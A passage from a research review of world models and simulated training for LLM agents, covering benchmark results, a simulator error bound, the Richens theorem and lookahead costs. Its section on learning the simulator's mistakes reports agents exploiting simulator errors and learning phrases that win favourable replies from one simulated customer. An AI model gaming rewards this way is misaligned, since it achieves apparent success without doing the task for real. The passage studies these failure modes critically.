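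Besides making practice harder, the instructions specified the format the simulator should use and the final state of the tools and environment that counted as success. Zuo and colleagues attribute the poor result of ordinary simulated RL to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. The agent may therefore have improved because the practice was harder, because the responses were more accurate, or both. Training with the extra information but without the added errors and omissions would separate these explanations.

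### Fictional worlds and live search

For search agents, Qwen-AgentWorld created about 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One world contains a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029, with real brands but invented models. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. The agent is also less likely to confuse invented facts with real ones than if the simulator had imitated an ordinary search engine.

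The simulator had instructions to "tease information without fully answering" in its search results, so the agent had to open pages. The test was WideSearch, where an agent fills in tables using the real web. The test's F1 score combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells it found. Simulated practice raised the F1 score of the 35-billion-parameter agent from 34.0 to 50.3 and that of a 397-billion-parameter agent from 70.1 to 74.0.

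Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, this agent reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the agent trained in the simulator. They conclude that training in a controlled simulation can work better than training in a real environment.

The two agents' training differed in more than the source of the search results. They must have practised on different questions, because a live search engine has no answers about the fictional worlds. The simulated results were also deliberately incomplete. Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per attempt, but the number of pages they opened rose from 2.5 to 4.0 with the simulator and fell to 1.5 with the live engine. The simulator-trained agent had learned to open more pages, which the instructions were meant to teach. A simple program could teach the same habit by shortening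 real search results, but Zuo and colleagues did not try this. Sixty training steps are also too few to show which agent would end up better.

Agents can even learn to search by training in fictional worlds, without a learned simulator. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and templates to generate articles about invented people and questions such as who is the sister of a friend of someone's parent. The agent retrieved the articles through an ordinary search index. After RL on about 55,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved on real search tasks, with its F1 score rising from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA and from 16.2 to 35.4 on the harder FRAMES. Training on real Wikipedia questions worked better for tests based on the same edition of Wikipedia, but it gave the Qwen models no advantage on newer tests.

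No model of the real web's dynamics was involved. Much of the gain in Qwen-AgentWorld's fictional worlds could likewise come from practice in breaking up questions and combining sources. The OpenClaw experiment, where simulator quality made a difference, is better evidence that learned dynamics matter.

The survey by Li and colleagues also mentions Simia-RL, in which a language model supplied both the responses and the rewards. The agent trained this way did better on OfficeBench than one trained in the real environment. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated responses were more consistent and easier to explore. If so, the simulator was again useful because it differed from the real environment.

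### World-model training as a warm-up

In another set of experiments, Zuo and colleagues trained the agent itself to predict environment responses, as in RWML. They applied the RL stage of world-model training to the internal 35-billion-parameter checkpoint. In each training example, the model predicted one response and made no tool calls. They then tested the model as an agent without further training.

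| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, F1 by cell | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including the last three, whose domains weren't in the world-model training. On WideSearch, learning to predict responses helped about as much as 60 steps of practice with a live search engine. Zuo and colleagues call this stage a warm-up, but they didn't follow it with agent RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would remain after such training.

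The experiment also lacks a control that received the same amount of RL on another task. The released Qwen3.5-35B model, which has presumably had more general training than the internal checkpoint, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench before any simulated practice. World-model training brought the checkpoint to roughly that level, but other kinds of RL might have done the same.

Zuo and colleagues looked for a more direct link in the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent's explicit predictions of what would happen next were right 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. The original agent wrongly expected a change to the routing settings to fix this and tried one setting after another until time ran out. The trained agent predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting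 the routing settings, so it changed the list of accepted recipients and completed the task. Prediction clearly replaced blind trial and error in this case, but Zuo and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

RL reinforces any action that earns a reward, even if the action works only because the simulator is wrong. In the ALFWorld test by Long and colleagues, an agent that had not trained in the simulator still succeeded there through commands that the real game rejects. Training would make such commands more frequent.

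*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on walking policies trained in learned simulators of a four-legged robot. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of their 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so they had no examples of failure to learn from. In simulators with a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In a physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A language model can have the same gap even if it accurately predicts records from competent agents.

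Customer-service training has a related problem when a language model plays the customer. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that trained with a very predictable simulated customer. Its reward rose faster and higher, but it performed worse when another model played the customer, because it had learned phrases that got favourable replies from one model. More varied simulated customers reduced the problem.

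Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves in the real environment after an update in DreamGym:

$$\text{real gain} \geq \text{simulated gain} - \text{update penalty} - 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right).$$

The simulated gain is an estimate based on the old policy's behaviour, and the update penalty grows with the size of the change to the policy. $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the simulator's largest errors in rewards and transition probabilities, $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, no reward error and a transition error of 0.01, the last term is 3.6. An agent that receives a single reward of 1 at the end of a task can never gain more than 1, so the limit cannot guarantee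 any improvement in this case. Because the errors are worst cases over all states and actions, one badly modelled action is enough to make the limit useless. Evidence for DreamGym's results therefore has to come from tests in the real environments.

Qwen-AgentWorld's agents also improved on separate tasks with real tools and live search, which would be unlikely if they had mainly learned the simulator's mistakes. But Zuo and colleagues don't report a consistency ratio or compare success inside the simulator with success outside it, so we don't know how many of those mistakes the agents learned.

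Their programmed checks give some idea of the risk, because they include actions that fail in the real environment, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The larger simulator produced a suitable error for 77.7% of these actions in terminals and 62.5% in software engineering. In the remaining cases, an agent could be rewarded for something that doesn't work. The simulator's training data may contribute to this, because Zuo and colleagues removed stretches in which an agent repeatedly produced bad output, got an error and tried again, as an untrained agent is likely to do.

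Qwen-AgentWorld has also performed poorly when used to advise agents. In tool-calling tests by Zhu and colleagues, always following its proposed calls lowered a Llama-3.1-8B agent's scores. However, its developers did not train it to propose calls.

Agents could still learn shortcuts in a simulator that made no errors. In PhantomEnvironments, the search index is real and the answers are exact. But when Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as a rare attribute of the person, agents learned to copy that detail into a single query to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into parts and did worse on real search tasks.

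### Real interactions and wasted steps

Chen and colleagues did count real interactions in training, but they left out the simulator's own data. They also report that training for WebArena took a fifth to a third as long in DreamGym as in the real environment.

Zuo and colleagues want Qwen-AgentWorld to provide environments that are otherwise unavailable and control over how those environments behave. They say explicitly that cutting costs is not the purpose. More than 10 million trajectories equal over 500 of the ALFWorld training runs by Feng and colleagues, at 19,200 attempts each. A simulated response can also require far more computation than a real one. To predict the output of a command that counts the bytes in a file, the model counted the text character by character up to 53. A real terminal returns the count almost instantly.

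Neither paper measures whether agents waste fewer steps after training. Both omit counts of invalid and repeated actions, and an agent can succeed more often without wasting fewer steps. The closest evidence is the number of tool calls in the WideSearch comparison. Training with live search reduced the combined number of searches and page openings from 7.5 to 5.0 per attempt, while training in the simulator left it at about 7.5. The simulator-trained agent also scored higher, so its extra calls were not necessarily wasted.

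## What the cases share and where they differ

The table gives one representative comparison for each main case. Each arrow points from the comparison method's result to the result with the world model. Success rates and scores are on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Case | What it predicts | Training data | Use | Compared with | Success or score | Direct measure of waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WKM | Likely places, order of work, progress so far | Expert runs and the agent's own | Advice at each step | ETO, Mistral-7B | ALFWorld unseen, 71.4 → 76.9 | Runs with an invalid action, 36.6% → 29.9% |
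| World State Generator | Conditions to aim for | 238,563 rewritten plans | Advice after a failure | Prompted planner, Gemma4-31B | ScienceWorld, 35.8 → 44.4 | Failed conditions merely reworded, 28% → 7% |
| WMA | Change to a web page | 14,000 recorded steps | Lookahead | No lookahead, GPT-4o | WebArena, 12.8 → 16.6 | Not reported |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | Change to a web page | 3.1 million recorded actions | Lookahead | No lookahead, GPT-4o | VisualWebArena, 17.6 → 21.9 | Not reported |
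| Purchase check | Next page, task completion | 70,000 GPT-4o runs | Check before buying | No check, GPT-4o | WebShop, 29.4 → 34.9 | Not reported |
| Imagine-then-Plan | Next observation | Expert runs and the agent's own | Lookahead of variable length | Expert fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, 70.7 → 88.6 | Not reported |
| WorldEvolver, unfiltered | Next observation | No training, only a memory of past steps | Prediction for each drafted action | ReAct, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, 23.9 → 24.6 | Valid actions, 72% → 80% |
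| WorldCoder | Next state and reward | About 50 of its own actions in Sokoban | Search inside a program | Deep RL | No comparable rate | Real actions for learning, over 1 million → 50 |
| DreamGym | Next observation, task completion | 3,600 recorded runs | Practice before real RL | Real RL only, Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop, 65.0 → 75.0 | Real steps in RL, 80,000 → 5,000 (without the simulator's data) |
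| Qwen-AgentWorld | Environment's response | Over 10 million runs | Practice | No simulated practice, Qwen3.5-35B | Claw-Eval, 65.4 → 69.7 | Not reported |
| RWML | Next observation, by meaning | 15,813 of the agent's own steps | Training stage before RL | RL alone, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld, 81.0 → 87.9 | Repeated or ineffective turns, 5.5 → 4.0 |
| PaW | Next observation | The attempts made for RL | Extra loss during RL | GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld, 70.0 → 77.9 | Not reported |
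| ECHO | Terminal output | The attempts made for RL | Extra loss during RL | GRPO, Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 2.7 → 5.2 | Turns per attempt, 24.3 → 19.8 |

Every success rate in the table rose, although WorldEvolver and DreamGym did worse in some of their other comparisons. Six of the thirteen rows have no measure of waste, and the other seven rarely use the same one. Either success or waste can also improve with little change in the other. With WorldEvolver's predictions, the share of valid actions rose by 8 points, but the agent completed only one more task. RWML raised success by almost 7 points, while the average run stayed about the same length.

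The length of the observations largely determines what a system predicts. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li and colleagues conclude that predicting full observations suits compact environments such as text games, while predicting descriptions of changes suits long, repetitive web pages. RWML simplifies its target for customer-service tools by having the agent predict only the structure of a response. The researchers masked the database values to keep the agent from memorising them.

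The sources of data differ even more. For Simia, according to the survey, a language model played the user, the agent and the environment, producing over 90,000 transitions without access to a real environment. PaW and ECHO need no separate data collection, since RL produces their training examples anyway.

### Scores from different test setups

Success rates from different rows are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Without a world model, GPT-5 succeeded on 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks in *From Word to World*, by Li and colleagues, but on only 49.3% in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, whose setup differs in several ways.

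| | Study with 91.0% | Study with 49.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 200 games from the AgentGym collection | ALFWorld's own seen and unseen tasks |
| Prompt | Promises a list of allowed actions every turn | ReAct-style prompt |
| History | All earlier turns, with the agent's thoughts | A limited number of turns, not specified |
| Step limit | 50 turns (stated for recording the training runs) | 30 steps |

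The choice of tasks seems to explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on other tasks, and it scored 71.6% in known room types with new layouts and 74.0% in unfamiliar rooms. Yu and colleagues report 51.6% on seen tasks and 44.8% on unseen ones. These test sets probably differ too, since 71.6% is not a possible score on the 140 official seen tasks, and 74.0% is not possible on the 134 unseen ones.

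That still leaves a gap of 20 to 29 points. A short history could make an agent search the same drawer twice, and a 30-step limit cuts off long searches. Neither group varied the prompt, history and step limit separately, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

Applying the same correction to every model's score would not make the two studies comparable, because the gap between their results varies by model. GPT-4.1 scored 23 points lower in the second study (44.1%) than in the first (67.2%), and GPT-5 scored 42 points lower. GPT-5 therefore leads GPT-4.1 by 24 points in the first study and by 5 in the second.

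The same thing happened within one paper when Yu and colleagues switched tau2-bench to its official settings, which allow more steps and use a different simulated customer. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59.3% to 80.3%, while the agent trained by RL alone did not improve. GPT-5's lead over the agent trained with RWML and RL grew from 15.6 to 34.3 points. The RL agents had trained with a Qwen model as the customer and a 30-step limit, so they may have learned behaviour that suited those conditions.

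### A few critical steps

The number of steps in a task only weakly predicts its difficulty, even in identical setups. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to act as world models in 31 text environments, with tasks from washing clothes to forging a key. They wrote a rule-based solution for each environment and confirmed over 200 runs that it worked.

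In one test, the model had to predict the outcome of the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution. Accuracy fell as the predicted share grew, but tasks with longer solutions were not consistently harder. In another test, the model proposed up to ten of roughly 800 available actions at each step. At a few steps, it almost never proposed the right one. Yang and colleagues conclude that these critical steps determine a task's difficulty more than its length does.

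An agent could therefore use a world model to skip five routine steps and still fail at the one that matters. Average prediction accuracy can also be high despite such a failure, and even a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse choice. Yang and colleagues give the example of two actions with true values of 80 and 100. If a model rates the second action at 200, the agent still chooses correctly, whereas a rating of 70 is closer to the true value but leads it to choose the first action.

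The study accepts only one solution per task, so some of the apparently critical steps may have had other good actions. Its outcome test used only solutions that work, so it doesn't show how often a model approves a plan that will fail, which is the most important error before an irreversible action.

### Weak and strong agents

Li and colleagues found that the WebShop purchase check helped agents of medium ability most. The two strongest agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, gained only a few points. The weakest, GPT-4o-mini, gained even less, probably because rejecting wrong products does not much help an agent that seldom finds the right one.

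Strong agents also have fewer failures left to prevent. At best, checks cut GPT-4-turbo's failures by 19%, Claude's by 10% and GPT-4o-mini's by 2%. By this measure Claude benefited second most of the seven agents, so the evidence that an external check helps strong agents less is weak.

RWML appears to show the opposite pattern, since it helped stronger starting models more on tau2-bench. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough reasoning ability to turn what it has learned about the environment into better decisions.

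Both patterns can hold because "strong" refers to different models. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 31.9% on tau2-bench, compared with 48.7% for GPT-4.1 and 59.3% for GPT-5. The benefit of a world model might be small for agents that can't use predictions, grow with ability, and shrink again once an agent can predict well enough by itself.

The methods also differ in what the agent must do: an external check gives it a finished judgement, whereas an agent trained to predict outcomes must work out for itself how to act on its predictions. Even so, PaW, which also trains the agent to predict, helped a smaller model more than a larger one. With GRPO on ALFWorld, it added 7.9 points to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score and 3.0 to that of the 7-billion model, which had started from a higher score. Testing both methods on the same tasks with the same range of models would help show how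 the benefit of each depends on model size.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Theory gives a reason to expect that capable agents can already predict their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes.

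The assumed environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent always takes the same action when given the same history and goal. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

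Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices are then enough to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.35, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. The limit shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often.

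The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate 35% of the time. The agent can press button A and succeed if the gate then opens at most $k$ times in 20 pulls, or press button B and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. For $k = 6$, B has the better chance (58%), and for $k = 7$, A does (60%). An optimal agent therefore switches from B to A between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, which reveals that the gate opens about 7 times in 20. A suboptimal agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise.

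The result holds only for goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching states in the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

Real agents violate some of these assumptions, but that may not matter much. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

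In ALFWorld, an agent can't see what is in closed drawers, and language models usually choose actions with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals in this version refer to the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds in general. For example, if all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing how one state leads to another.

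The extended proof also places no penalty on delay, so after the first choice, moving at random is an optimal way for the agent to achieve its goals. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still waste steps on blind trial and error. Cifuentes notes that adding a time penalty might make the theorem false.

The theorem also doesn't show that adding an explicit world model helps, because it doesn't compare agent designs. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They still argue that the result favours designs with explicit models, since an agent has to learn a model anyway and these designs can work on that problem directly. This is a reasonable motivation for research.

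One argument against a separate world model is that it may only repeat what a capable agent has already learned. A separate model can still help if it has information the agent lacks, such as records from a particular company's website, or if the agent has the knowledge but fails to use it when choosing an action.

### Tests with newer agents

Strong agents almost never fail on some benchmarks. In TextWorld, five of the seven agents that Li and colleagues tested succeeded on every task. GPT-5 reached 97.5% on the telecom tasks of tau2-bench in the official setup. A world model can hardly raise the success rate on these tasks, though it could still reduce the number of steps. Other benchmarks leave more room for improvement. In Li and colleagues' study, the best agents reached 68.2% in ScienceWorld (GPT-5) and 61.0% in WebShop (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

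Both of those models date from 2025, and none of the studies behind the main table pairs its world model with a frontier agent from the autumn of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other experiments and is mixed. Lookahead helped slightly on phone tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, while GPT-5.4 benefited from simulated attempts on AppWorld only when the system combined several predictions per step. In ARC-AGI-3, a checked program reduced the number of actions GPT-5.6 Sol needed at its maximum setting but didn't change its success. If this last result is typical, the main benefit for strong agents may be efficiency, which most studies don't measure.

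### When lookahead is worth its cost

Predictions cost money and time, so an agent should look ahead only if it saves more than it spends. For one task, the condition is

$$N k c < S v + F w.$$

$N$ is the number of steps at which the agent looks ahead, $k$ is the number of candidate actions, and $c$ is the cost of predicting and scoring one outcome. On the other side, $S$ is the number of real steps saved, $v$ is the cost of a real step, $F$ is the reduction in the probability of failure, and $w$ is the cost of a failure. The dollar amounts in the next two examples are invented, except for one attributed to Trace2Env.

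In a cheap text game, an agent uses lookahead to evaluate three candidates at each of 20 steps. At $0.002 per prediction, this costs $0.12. Lookahead saves four real steps worth $0.002 each and lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points, and each failure costs $0.10. The benefit is $0.008 + $0.005 = $0.013, so lookahead costs about nine times what it saves.

Now suppose an agent is booking a non-refundable $200 ticket. At each of ten steps, it predicts the outcomes of three candidate actions at $0.05 per prediction, for a total of $1.50. This saves no steps, but it lowers the chance of buying the wrong ticket from 5% to 3%, which is worth $4.00 on average, more than the predictions cost. A single check before the final click would cost only $0.05 and might prevent most of the same mistakes.

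The price of a prediction can reverse this result. Each terminal prediction in Trace2Env cost $0.19. At that price, looking ahead at every step would cost $5.70, more than the expected benefit. A single check would still be worthwhile if it reduced the rate of wrong purchases by even 0.1 percentage points.

The formula leaves out training and false alarms. Training adds $0.50 per task if a $5,000 model serves 10,000 tasks. A false alarm, in which the check rejects the right ticket, wastes time and may lose the sale.

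### Controls for a fair comparison

Most of the comparisons in the main table give the agent with a world model some other advantage too. A fair test would need these controls:

- The agent without a world model should train on the same recorded steps, including the failures. The warm-up experiment by Li and colleagues lacked this control.
- Both agents should get the same amount of training computation and the same number of real attempts. For RWML, this means extending the RL baseline. One RL run by Yu and colleagues took about 28 hours on two graphics processors for ALFWorld and five days on eight for tau2-bench, so the longer baseline would be fairly cheap in the first case and expensive in the second.
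- When the agents act, the one without predictions should be able to spend the same computation on sampling more actions, reasoning for longer or taking more real steps. Some of the web and phone experiments included part of this control.
- A further version should receive predictions that belong to a different action. If it does equally well, the content of the predictions is not what helps. PaW's developers did something similar during training when they shuffled the observations.
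- All agents should have the same tasks, prompt, history and step limit, and the researchers should repeat each run several times. They should report invalid and repeated actions as well as success, and compare step counts on tasks that both agents completed, so that a change in the failure rate doesn't look like a change in efficiency.
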